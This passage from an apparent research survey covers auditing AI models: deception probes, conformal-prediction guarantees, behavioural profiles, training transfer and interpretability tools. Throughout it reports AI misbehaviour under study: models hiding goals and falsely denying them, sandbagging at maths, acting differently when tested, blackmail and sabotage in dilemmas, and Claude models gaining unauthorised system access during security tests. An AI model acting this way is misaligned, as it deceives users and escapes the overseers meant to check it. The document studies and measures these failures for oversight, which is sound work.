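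More varied training data seems to help a great deal. Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI assembled 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds and trained probes on about 153,000 of them. On hidden tasks in two simulated environments, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, slightly higher than those of language models that read the agents' actions. The probes were still improving when the training data ran out. They also did well on most of the kinds of model that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide something, which suggests that narrow training data caused part of the earlier failure.

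But the results varied by model. Across eight models with hidden goals, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five, 0.81 for a sixth, 0.83 for a seventh, and 0.63 for the last, which underperformed at maths. The researchers think this model may not have believed it had the goal when they asked. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when they put an example of the behaviour in the conversation.

A reading can depend on context even within a single model, as it did in one of the eight. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained that model to recommend a fictional cloud company to enterprise customers and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of the false denials, with 2% false alarms, when the instructions described the user as an enterprise customer, but it caught only 2% of them when the instructions described a free user. The model behaves normally with free users, so it may not represent the denial as false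 there. The probe may be measuring the model's belief correctly in both cases, but an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would get a clean reading from a model with a hidden goal.

### Errors by type of input

Kramár and colleagues report their probes' errors separately for different kinds of prompt. The table gives percentages for three probes and for a language model instructed to do the same job. The last column gives the overall error, weighted the same way as for the threshold.

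| Monitor | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed attacks over several messages | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 6.2 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 3.5 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 2.0 |

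The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, has an overall error only 0.9 points higher than the selected probe's. Yet it misses 88% of attacks in long prompts, compared with 3% for the selected probe. None of these probes was trained on long prompts. The selected probe handles them better because it scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score. No monitor in the study was best on every kind of prompt.

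A developer might have considered the two probes nearly interchangeable if the researchers had not thought to test long prompts separately. The selected probe may fail on other kinds of input that nobody has tested.

### Guarantees on average and guarantees for each input

Statisticians have studied whether any method could give a guarantee for each input, not just on average. They start from conformal prediction, which turns the output of any model into a set of possible answers with a known error rate. Suppose an operator has 99 labelled conversations that were not used to train the monitor. The operator calculates how far the monitor's score was from the true label for each one, and takes the 90th smallest of these errors as a limit. For a new conversation, the operator lists every label that would keep the error within the limit. The list may contain "deceptive", "honest", both or neither.

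If the new conversation comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The list therefore contains the true label with a probability of at least 90%. This is marginal coverage:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where X is the input, Y is the true label, C(X) is the list and α is the permitted error rate, here 10%. The guarantee is an average over inputs. It would hold if the list were right for every input in nine-tenths of conversations and wrong for every input in the rest. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns that for language models, the average can hide too much coverage on easy prompts and too little on hard ones.

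Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor could be right 95% of the time overall and never right for patients under 25. A patient would prefer conditional coverage, which has to hold at every value *x* of the input:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

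Vladimir Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, had already proved that no useful method can achieve this without assumptions about the data. If no exact input ever recurs, any method that meets the condition for every possible distribution must give prediction intervals of infinite average length at almost every input. This is because no amount of data can rule out unusual behavior at one exact input *x*.

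Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, one that holds for every subgroup containing at least a share δ of the population. A simple way to get it is to use a method that is wrong for at most αδ of all cases. Even if all its errors fall in one subgroup of share δ, it is wrong for at most αδ/δ = α of that subgroup. To guarantee 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of patients, the doctor would use intervals with 99.5% coverage overall, which are usually much wider.

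Their main theorem is that no method can do essentially better. Let L(q) be the shortest average length of an interval with overall coverage *q*, for someone who knows the true distribution. Any method with the subgroup guarantee must have an average length of at least

the minimum over c between 0 and 1 of [(1 − α)/(1 − cα)] × L(1 − cαδ)

With c = 1, this is L(1 − αδ), the length in the simple solution. With smaller values of *c*, the intervals are even wider, except that some are empty, which is no more useful to a patient.

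### The risk of a single input

Auditors often want to know m(x), the probability that a model misbehaves on one input. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves a similar limit for such probabilities. The limit arises because data with one run per input can't distinguish a model whose risk is spread evenly across inputs from one whose risk is concentrated on some of them. An interval for m(x) computed without assumptions has to allow for both cases and everything in between.

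If the average risk is 2%, at most 5% of inputs can have a risk of 40% or more, because 5% of inputs at 40% would already account for the whole average. An auditor who knows the average can therefore say that an input's risk is between 0% and 40% and be right for at least 95% of inputs. More data hardly helps, because Barber's bound implies that an interval with this coverage must average at least 20 percentage points in length, even if every input has the same 2% risk.

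These theorems assume that inputs never repeat exactly, but text is made of a finite set of tokens, so it can repeat. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, show that whether the limit still applies depends on how many distinct inputs account for most of the data. It applies if this number is far larger than the square of the sample size, because almost no input then appears twice. If the number is far smaller, the intervals can shrink as the sample grows. With a million conversations, the dividing line is around a trillion distinct inputs. A service that receives mostly short, standard requests may fall below it, but long conversations almost never repeat word for word.

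An auditor can get around the limit for m(x) by running the same input many times. Repetition doesn't help with a probe's reading, because the score will be the same each time, apart from rounding, whether or not it is right. To check the score, someone has to establish the truth about that conversation, for example by comparing what the agent did with the records of the system it was using.

A critic of averages can't reasonably ask for a monitor with a proven error rate on every input if the only evidence is labels on other inputs. To say more about one conversation, the auditor needs either direct evidence about it or an assumption, such as that inputs with similar activations carry similar risks.

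### Guarantees for chosen groups

Guarantees are possible for groups that the auditor names in advance. The simplest method sets a separate threshold for each group, using labelled cases from that group. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, extend this to groups that overlap, such as long conversations and conversations about medicine. In one version of their method, the coverage in each group G satisfies

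1 − α ≤ coverage in G ≤ 1 − α + (number of groups) / [(n + 1) × P(G)]

where *n* is the number of labelled cases and P(G) is the group's share of all cases. With 20 groups, 9,999 labelled conversations and a target of 90%, a group that makes up 5% of conversations would have coverage between 90% and 94%.

The auditor can't name an unlimited number of groups. They might want a guarantee for "conversations like this one", meaning all those whose activations lie within some distance of it. Barber and colleagues show that when *n* cases are labelled, each is described by *d* numbers, and *d* is at least 2*n* + 1, a slightly stronger form of the guarantee for all such neighbourhoods is no better than the simple solution with very wide intervals. This result would apply to an auditor with 8,000 activations per conversation and 3,000 labelled conversations, because 8,000 is more than 6,001. Describing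 each conversation with far fewer numbers, or labelling far more conversations, could make useful guarantees possible.

Testing many groups also raises the chance that the guarantee fails for at least one of them. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) considers guarantees that each hold with a stated confidence. If 20 independent guarantees each have a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 64%. To keep that chance below 5%, the auditor can limit each guarantee's chance of failing to 0.25%, which requires more data or a more cautious threshold.

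All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), a method set to 90% coverage achieved 90.0% in the first round of questions but 73.9% in a condition with unanimous wrong answers. An operator whose users or model have changed since calibration therefore needs new labels.

A guarantee for each of several groups doesn't extend to their overlap. Suppose a monitor has 90% coverage for long conversations, for medical conversations and for conversations in Portuguese. It could still be wrong about every long medical conversation in Portuguese if these are rare enough. The operator can add that combination as a separate group, but would have to think of it and find enough labelled examples.

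## What can be said about a model's dispositions

Developers often describe a model in broader terms than its error rate in one kind of conversation, for example by calling it honest. This is a claim about a disposition, and it could refer to an average, a trait or a profile. A claim about an average means that the model rarely deceives users across some set of inputs. A claim about a trait means that a common cause makes the model truthful in many kinds of conversation. A claim about a profile specifies how often the model is truthful under each of several conditions.

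Suppose two models deceive users at these rates:

| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks a factual question | 2% | 0% |
| The user wants praise for weak work | 2% | 0% |
| The truth would cost the operator a sale | 2% | 6% |

If the three conditions are equally common, both models average 2%. The profiles show that Model B is safer for answering questions and riskier for selling things. Neither the averages nor the profiles show whether a trait causes these rates. To find out, an auditor could change something that ought to affect honesty in general, such as the model's training, and check whether the rates in all three conditions change together.

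None of these claims requires a model to have feelings or a human-like mind. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review research on giving psychological tests to models. They use the word "construct" for a systematic pattern in a model's responses, without assuming a psychological state behind it. They consider it a basic question for the field whether a construct such as personality means the same thing for a model as for a human.

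### Factors across models and within one model

A factor summarises how scores vary together, so it depends on what the researcher varied. Suppose a researcher tests 30 language models and finds that the ones that flatter users more also invent more citations. A single factor, which the researcher might call dishonesty, could account for the correlation. But the correlation may exist only because some developers train against both problems and others against neither. Within each model, flattery and invented citations could still be unrelated, so an instruction that stops the flattery could have no effect on the citations. Molenaar raised the same objection to factor models of people.

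Consistent answers from one model don't establish a trait. A model that passes 50 honesty tests may have a general tendency to be honest, or its developer may have trained it on each test separately. A researcher who records only one answer to each question also has no variation within the model to analyse. The researcher would have to vary the conditions, such as the instructions or the earlier conversation, and see whether the answers to different questions shift together.

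*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) looked for tendencies that models from the same developer share. Eighteen models from six developers filled in blanks in short passages by choosing among five options, which ran from 1 to 5 on a scale such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) or false balance (treating two sides as equally well supported when the evidence favours one). On 14 of the 18 scales, one end counted as a failure, and Bosnjakovic ranked five of the developers on each of these. Anthropic had the lowest or second-lowest failure score on 13 of them, and Meta had the highest on 10.

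Kendall's W measures how well such rankings agree. It is 1 if every scale puts the developers in the same order and 0 if the developers all have the same average rank. Here the average ranks ran from 1.64 for Anthropic to 4.50 for Meta, and W was 0.527, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.49 between any two scales. The scales overlap, since five concern sycophancy and two measure false balance in opposite directions. But the agreement isn't only a result of this overlap, because the published ranks still give a W of 0.46 without the five sycophancy scales and one of the two for false balance.

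A developer's rank can still be wrong for a particular model. Meta had the worst average for false balance largely because of one small model, which scored 2.23. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.34, better than all three of the Anthropic models. On most scales, models from the same developer differed from each other about as much as the developers' averages did. Newer major versions also had lower failure scores than their predecessors in 26 of 30 comparisons. Bosnjakovic did not test whether a common factor explains the answers, or whether the scores predict behaviour outside the test. The results therefore support a claim about developers' averages, but not about a trait inside any one model.

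### If-then signatures

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about human traits. For decades, they found only weak correlations between how conscientious or friendly people were in one situation and in another. Many responded by averaging each person's behaviour over many situations and treating the variation as error. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argued that some of the variation is a stable characteristic of the person. They described it with statements such as "if A happens, she does X, but if B happens, she does Y". They compared averages to climate data, which correctly show that San Francisco is cooler than Los Angeles but don't explain why the weather changes from day to day.

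Their main evidence came from a summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. Over six weeks, observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded the child's behaviour in five situations: when another child teased or threatened them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. The researchers then compared each child with the others in the same situation:

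z(i, s) = [child *i*'s rate in situation *s* − average rate in *s*] / standard deviation in *s*

This removes differences that all the children share, such as a general tendency to be more aggressive after teasing, and leaves a profile of five scores for each child. The researchers calculated each child's profile from two separate sets of observations and correlated the two. If the variation had been only error, these correlations would have averaged zero.

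One child was much more verbally aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. The two versions of this child's profile had a correlation of 0.89. A second child was most aggressive when another child was friendly, and the two versions of that child's profile had a correlation of 0.49. Across all the children, the average correlation was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. The profiles were therefore partly stable, but much of the variation remained unexplained.

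The AI Security Institute's results for Astra are a simple profile of this kind, because the rate of attacks on outside targets depended on the instructions about internet access. Developers sometimes describe dispositions conditionally too. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

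### Whether a model's answers are stable

A profile is useful for prediction only if it recurs. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested how stable models' answers to personality questionnaires are. Its test, PERSIST, collected more than two million responses from 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters. The models rated from 1 to 5 how well statements such as "is talkative" described them. Some questionnaires used statements rewritten for AI, such as "I generate lengthy, detailed responses".

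In the main experiment, the researchers asked a model the questions one after another in the same conversation and repeated this with 250 different orders. Changing only the order could shift the scores considerably. Larger models were more consistent, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3. A model would have a standard deviation of 0.3 on a single question if it answered 4 in 90% of the orders and 5 in the rest.

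Other changes had mixed effects. When Tosato and colleagues kept the earlier questions and answers in the conversation, the answers of the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters varied much more, while those of the four larger models varied less. Telling the models to play a Buddhist monk reduced the variation, and telling them to play a person with schizophrenia increased it. Reasoning before answering also increased the variation on the rewritten questionnaires. Some of that increase may come from random sampling, because the researchers ran the reasoning experiments at a temperature of 0.6 and the others at 0.

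Tosato and colleagues' results don't establish their suggestion that current models lack the architecture needed for consistent behaviour. At a temperature of 0, a model should give almost the same answers whenever it gets the same questions in the same order, so the order must cause most of the variation. Its effect could follow a rule. For example, a model might always rate itself as less reliable after a question about laziness. The spread over 250 orders doesn't show whether such rules exist. The answers are also self-reports, which may not match what the model does.

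Some studies have found answers that are stable under fixed conditions but shift when the conditions change. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) ran 50 separate conversations with each simulated patient, and the score was identical every time for 30% of the combinations of question and condition. Yet in four of five models, symptom scores rose over a neutral conversation of nine exchanges. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found that personality scores varied little over five trials in neutral conditions but changed with the location or event in the scenario. These patterns look more like profiles than random instability, although researchers would have to repeat the measurements under each condition to be sure.

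Older results are less favourable. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) had models play many characters and checked whether the characters stayed in the same order on each personal value when the topic of conversation changed. Every model was less stable than humans. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025), which draws on Mischel and Shoda's theory, found that scores varied widely across repeated tests and question wordings.

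Self-reports can also remain stable while behaviour changes. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the self-ratings of models playing high-intensity personas rose by an average of only 0.20 between turns 6 and 18 of a conversation. Observers' ratings of the same personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the researchers had written the persona. An auditor who relied on the self-ratings would have missed the change.

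### How much of the variation is stable

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from lasting differences between individuals:

ICC = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + variance within individuals)

It is 1 if each individual always gets the same score and 0 if all individuals have the same long-run average.

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, calculated this measure for people rather than models. They took three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, each from a different forum, and used software and a language model to estimate 26 characteristics from every post, including personality traits, values and attitudes to risk. The average ICC was 0.27, so on average 27% of the variance came from differences between users and 73% from differences between posts by the same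 user. They attribute the 73% mainly to context, but it also includes measurement error, which may be large because the scores from their two methods for the same characteristic had an average correlation of only 0.06.

Averages can be reliable even if the ICC is low. If we average *k* scores for each person, the share of the variance in those averages that reflects lasting differences is

k × ICC / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC]

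With an ICC of 0.27, stable differences between users account for 27% of the variance in single posts and 88% of the variance in averages of twenty posts. Twenty posts would therefore rank users quite well, but one post would be a poor guide to the next. Similarly, an audit with many inputs can rank models reliably even if it can't predict how any of them will respond to a particular input.

An auditor can also calculate an ICC within one model by treating each input as an individual and repeated runs as its occasions. If M is the overall failure rate and m(x) is the risk of input *x*, then

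ICC = variance of m(x) / [M(1 − M)]

This is 0 for the evenly risky model and 1 for the patchy one.

However, an ICC calculated across situations counts a stable profile as instability. Suppose Model C always deceives users in sales conversations and never in medical ones, while Model D does the reverse. If the two kinds of conversation are equally common, both models deceive users 50% of the time, so the ICC is zero. Yet anyone who knows the model and the kind of conversation can predict the behaviour perfectly. An auditor can find such a pattern only by testing each model several times in each kind of situation, as the researchers at the summer camp did with children.

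### Whether training carries over to new situations

If one trait affects behaviour in many situations, training that changes it in one kind of situation should also change behaviour in the others. Experiments at Anthropic provide some evidence about this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, before and after different kinds of extra training. The tests were fictional dilemmas where the model could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

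| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice examples, the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it, whereas in the test the model had to act. Even so, three million tokens of advice reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. The model trained on advice also had the best overall result in a separate automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on the audit measures.

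The advice result suggests a common cause, because the model's behaviour changed in situations unlike the training examples. The test-like training result shows that a developer can improve a test score without much changing the disposition the test was meant to measure. These figures are all averages, so the training may still have made behaviour worse on some inputs. Success also depended on having a model rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

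The AI's name, an apparently irrelevant detail, also affected the results. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model then relied less on its safety training and more on what it had learned from science fiction about how AIs behave. A statement about how "Claude" behaves may therefore be less accurate when an operator gives the same model another name.

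In these experiments, some kinds of training carried over to new situations and others did not. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work, which limits how well they can predict what will happen in new settings. Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that researchers increasingly need interpretability to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. A developer therefore can't infer a general trait from successful training and has to test the model in situations unlike those in the training data.

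### Looking for dispositions inside the model

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that internal evidence, such as a model's activations, can't settle questions such as whether the model is honest unless researchers also study its behaviour in many contexts. The paper's main example is belief. Researchers often start with a list of what a belief should do: be accurate, fit with other beliefs, appear across topics and guide what the model writes. They then use probes to look for an internal state that does these things.

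But a state of acceptance could do all of them too. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Friedman and Duede point out that philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by what happens when circumstances change. A belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. A probe trained on a list of true and false sentences can't separate the two, because nothing in the list changes the evidence or the stakes.

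Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience. Nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather, and biologists had to see birds fly before they could ask what feathers contribute. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training, standing instructions, prompt, available tools and earlier conversation. They also want severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the claim about it were false.

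This argument strongly supports varying the context but gives weaker support for putting behaviour first. Researchers can also apply a probe in many contexts, as Lampinen and colleagues did when they followed a factuality direction through a conversation. Behaviour can mislead too, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge, if a model recognises a test and acts differently. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its text is a less complete record of how it reached a decision. An auditor who has evidence from both probes and behaviour can use each to check the other.

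### From a profile to unseen inputs

A profile can support some predictions that an average can't. If m(c) is the failure rate under condition *c* and q(c) is the share of inputs that meet this condition, the overall rate is

M = Σ q(c) × m(c), summed over all conditions *c*

An auditor who knows the rate for each condition can therefore predict the overall rate when the mix of inputs changes. In hacking challenges like the institute's, if 90% of the instructions ruled out internet access and 10% didn't mention it, we would expect Astra to attack outside targets in 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 12%, or about 1.6%, of runs. Each condition's rate is still an average, and the prediction fails if the new inputs differ from the tested ones in another way that matters.

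The choice of conditions therefore matters. According to Mischel and Shoda, earlier psychologists had usually defined situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodworking. But even if a child behaved very consistently in woodworking sessions, this would be little help in predicting the child's behaviour elsewhere. Teasing can happen anywhere. To find features like this, the researchers asked children and staff to describe other children and noted the conditions they mentioned, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses".

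For a model, "coding" and "customer service" are settings, like woodworking. A condition such as "the model can't finish the task without breaking a rule" could occur in either and might predict misbehaviour in both. Auditors have to find the relevant features by experiment, because a model may respond to details that people would ignore, such as the AI's name.

The number of conditions also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024 ways. By the rule of three, an auditor needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that the risk under one combination is below 0.1%. Testing every combination would therefore take about three million runs. The auditor could test far fewer combinations by assuming that each feature has a separate effect, but would then miss a model that misbehaves only when two particular features occur together.

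For a condition that nobody has tested, an auditor can check how well the profile has predicted behaviour in other new conditions. This requires leaving whole kinds of situation out of the profile, predicting what the model will do in them, and then testing it. The sample size is then the number of kinds of situation, not the number of runs. Suppose a model behaves well in 20 kinds of situation, drawn at random from all those it will meet. The auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that it would misbehave in less than about 14% of kinds, regardless of the number of runs in each.

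If a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, artificial tests provide evidence only about how it behaves when tested, not about how it behaves in real use. Replayed conversations reduce this problem, but they cover only situations that users have already brought to a model. Kutasov and colleagues likewise treat Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0% on their fictional dilemmas as a result for those tests, not a guarantee for all situations.

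## How to audit single inputs and still generalize

Psychologists who study one person at a time usually also want to learn about people in general. They first show by experiment that a change affects one person, then repeat the experiment with others and look for the reason whenever the result differs. Auditors can do the same with inputs.

### Experiments on one person

In a reversal design, the researcher measures someone's behaviour repeatedly, introduces a treatment, and later withdraws it. *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* gives the example of text messages that encourage a person to smoke less. If the person smokes less once the messages start, the cause could be a rise in cigarette prices at about the same time. If smoking increases when the messages stop and falls again when they resume, the price rise is an unlikely explanation.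 According to *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement*, professional guidelines recommend that researchers demonstrate the effect at least three times.

An auditor needs to alternate less between runs with and without the treatment, because resetting the model between runs removes most other possible causes. Alternating is still an easy precaution if the provider might change the model during the test. To test one message in a long conversation, the auditor can copy the text before it and continue the conversation with and without that message.

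Barlow and Nock (2009), in *Why Can't We Be More Idiographic in Our Research?*, explain how such experiments lead to general knowledge. A group study treats most differences between subjects as error, whereas a single-case researcher tries to find their causes. Barlow and Nock quote the psychologist Murray Sidman, who argued in 1960 that a result becomes more likely to recur with new subjects each time a researcher finds and controls a source of variability. Barlow and Nock recommend combining the two approaches. Once a trial has shown that a treatment works, researchers can study individuals to find out why its effects differ, adapt the treatment, and test the new version on individuals again.

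Normand (2016), in *Less Is More*, wants researchers to build general findings from ever larger collections of single-case experiments, and to use group comparisons mainly for practical questions, such as how well a treatment will work when many people receive it. Single-case experiments are a good way to discover the conditions under which an effect occurs, but it takes many of them to show how common the effect is. If a safety instruction works on all five of five randomly chosen inputs, it could still fail on up to 45% of inputs at the 95% confidence level.

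### Lesions in patients and in networks

In the 1980s the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza argued that researchers should not average over patients with brain damage. Researchers in his field infer how people normally read or speak from what a patient can no longer do after a stroke. They must work out from the patient's performance which part of the mental system the stroke has disabled. Two patients with the same diagnosis may have lost different parts, so their average may describe neither of them. Researchers could limit the average to patients with the same damage, but they would have to analyse each patient separately to find those patients, and Caramazza's collaborator Michael McCloskey asked what purpose the average would then serve.

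Schwartz and Dell, in *Case series investigations in cognitive neuropsychology*, reply that some patterns are visible only across patients. They recommend the case series, in which researchers give many patients the same tests and try to explain how they differ. In one series, 21 people with language disorders named pictures. Those with mild disorders mostly made errors of meaning, while those with severe ones often produced non-words. A single theory of gradually worsening damage could explain both kinds of error. A larger series then found patients who named pictures poorly but produced far fewer non-words than the trend predicted, and the researchers revised the theory. Zurif, Gardner and Brownell (1989), in *The case against the case against group studies*, considered it unproductive to choose between groups and single cases, and more useful to ask how best to form abstractions that matter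 for theory.

Caramazza's case for studying individuals assumes that all healthy people have roughly the same mental architecture, whereas Molenaar's relies on differences between people. Researchers who disable part of a neural network know exactly what they have disabled and can disable the same part for every input, so Caramazza's objection to averaging over unknown lesions doesn't apply. But the network may handle different inputs with different mechanisms, in which case the average effect of an identical lesion could still fail to describe its effect on any single input.

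Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, criticised neuropsychologists for a second assumption, that the undamaged parts of the brain go on working as they did before. Networks can violate this assumption too. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, describe a "hydra effect", in which disabling an apparently important component leaves the behaviour unchanged because another route can produce it. An auditor who disables one component on one input and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the component did nothing in the normal run.

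### Reading what a model computes on one prompt

An attribution graph traces how a model arrives at its output on a single prompt. Researchers replace parts of the network with a substitute made of features, which are units that tend to respond to recognisable concepts. They calculate how strongly each feature active on the prompt contributes to other features and to the output, and keep the most important connections. They can then check a suspected connection by suppressing a feature in the original model.

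Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used such graphs in 2025 to study the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", it had already represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the second line. The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published were successes. Even in those examples, they explained only a small fraction of the model's computation. If an auditor has one worrying conversation, a graph may therefore well not explain it.

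Natural-language autoencoders produce a text description of a model's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives the activation at one token and writes a description of it. The second copy, cut off at the layer the activation came from, receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The researchers measure accuracy as

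fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

The reconstruction score is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and 0 if the second copy does no better than always guessing the average activation. The autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8. The score doesn't show that the descriptions are true, because the training rewards only reconstruction. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalised large departures from that style.

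Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions indicated that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. The descriptions led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. The researchers also examined four conversations in which the model had switched to other languages, and again found references to the language in the descriptions well before the model used it.

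This case study led to a general finding because the cause lay in the training data, which could affect many conversations. But the evidence for the cause came from inspecting the data, since the descriptions alone would have left several explanations open. The descriptions often contain false details. When a text is about a dynasty, for example, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

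They also tested whether the descriptions reflect something that affects the output. For the couplet about the carrot, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, along with related words, and had the second copy convert both versions back into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's own activations. This made the model end the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", but only about half the time.

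Nobody can directly check whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared groups of transcripts. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for evaluations than for real use, and less often when the researchers made an evaluation more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions track the model's belief on average, but, as with a probe, it doesn't show that the description of any one conversation is correct.

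### Testing an explanation by editing the prompt

A correct explanation of one response should help predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE to collect such tests automatically. It works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. A second language model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
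3. An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments to explain the behaviour. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects new answers and measures how much more or less often the behaviour occurs.
4. A separate model judges how well the experiments support the explanation.

In one investigation, Google's Gemma made a mistake in a piece of code. The proposed explanation was that the names of the function's parameters had caused the mistake. The investigating agent could test this directly by renaming the parameters and checking whether the mistake went away, as a psychologist tests a treatment by withdrawing it. Thirty answers to each version are enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. If the behaviour occurs about half the time, the difference in its rate between two sets of 30 answers has a standard error of 13 percentage points.

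Karvonen and colleagues then used the measured results to evaluate interpretability tools. They gave a language model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, the original transcript and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour, and asked it to estimate the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also consult one of three tools up to five times: a natural-language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. All three had helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had deliberately altered.

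Predictors with any of the tools did no better here than one that only read the transcript. This held for two models under study, three families of predictor and several attempts to get more out of the tools. On the coding error, the natural-language autoencoder's description of a random number "between min and max" was a useful clue. But on other prompts, the tools missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. Their output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see, but almost never indicated whether one caused the other.

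The tools may be more useful in real audits than in the study, where most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in short stories. An auditor may instead want to know whether a model was knowingly deceiving a grader. Edits to the prompt can't always settle that, and activations may contain evidence that the transcript lacks. The researchers still recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, and they want audit reports to separate what a tool revealed from what a reader could have learned from the transcript.

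An auditor who can run the model gets better evidence of what caused a behaviour by editing the prompt than by describing the model's activations. The auditor should make several different edits for each suspected cause. If every edit that removes a deadline also shortens the prompt, more edits of the same kind won't show whether the deadline or the length mattered. Medina and Fischer-Baum (2017) make a similar point about brain scans in *Single-case cognitive neuropsychology in the age of big data*. Combining 500 studies doesn't isolate one mental process if most of the studies also involve another.

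The experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both models became much better at predicting whether removing a hint from a question would change their answer, although the training had not included hints. General knowledge from thousands of cases can therefore improve predictions about a new one.

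### Explanations that fit noise

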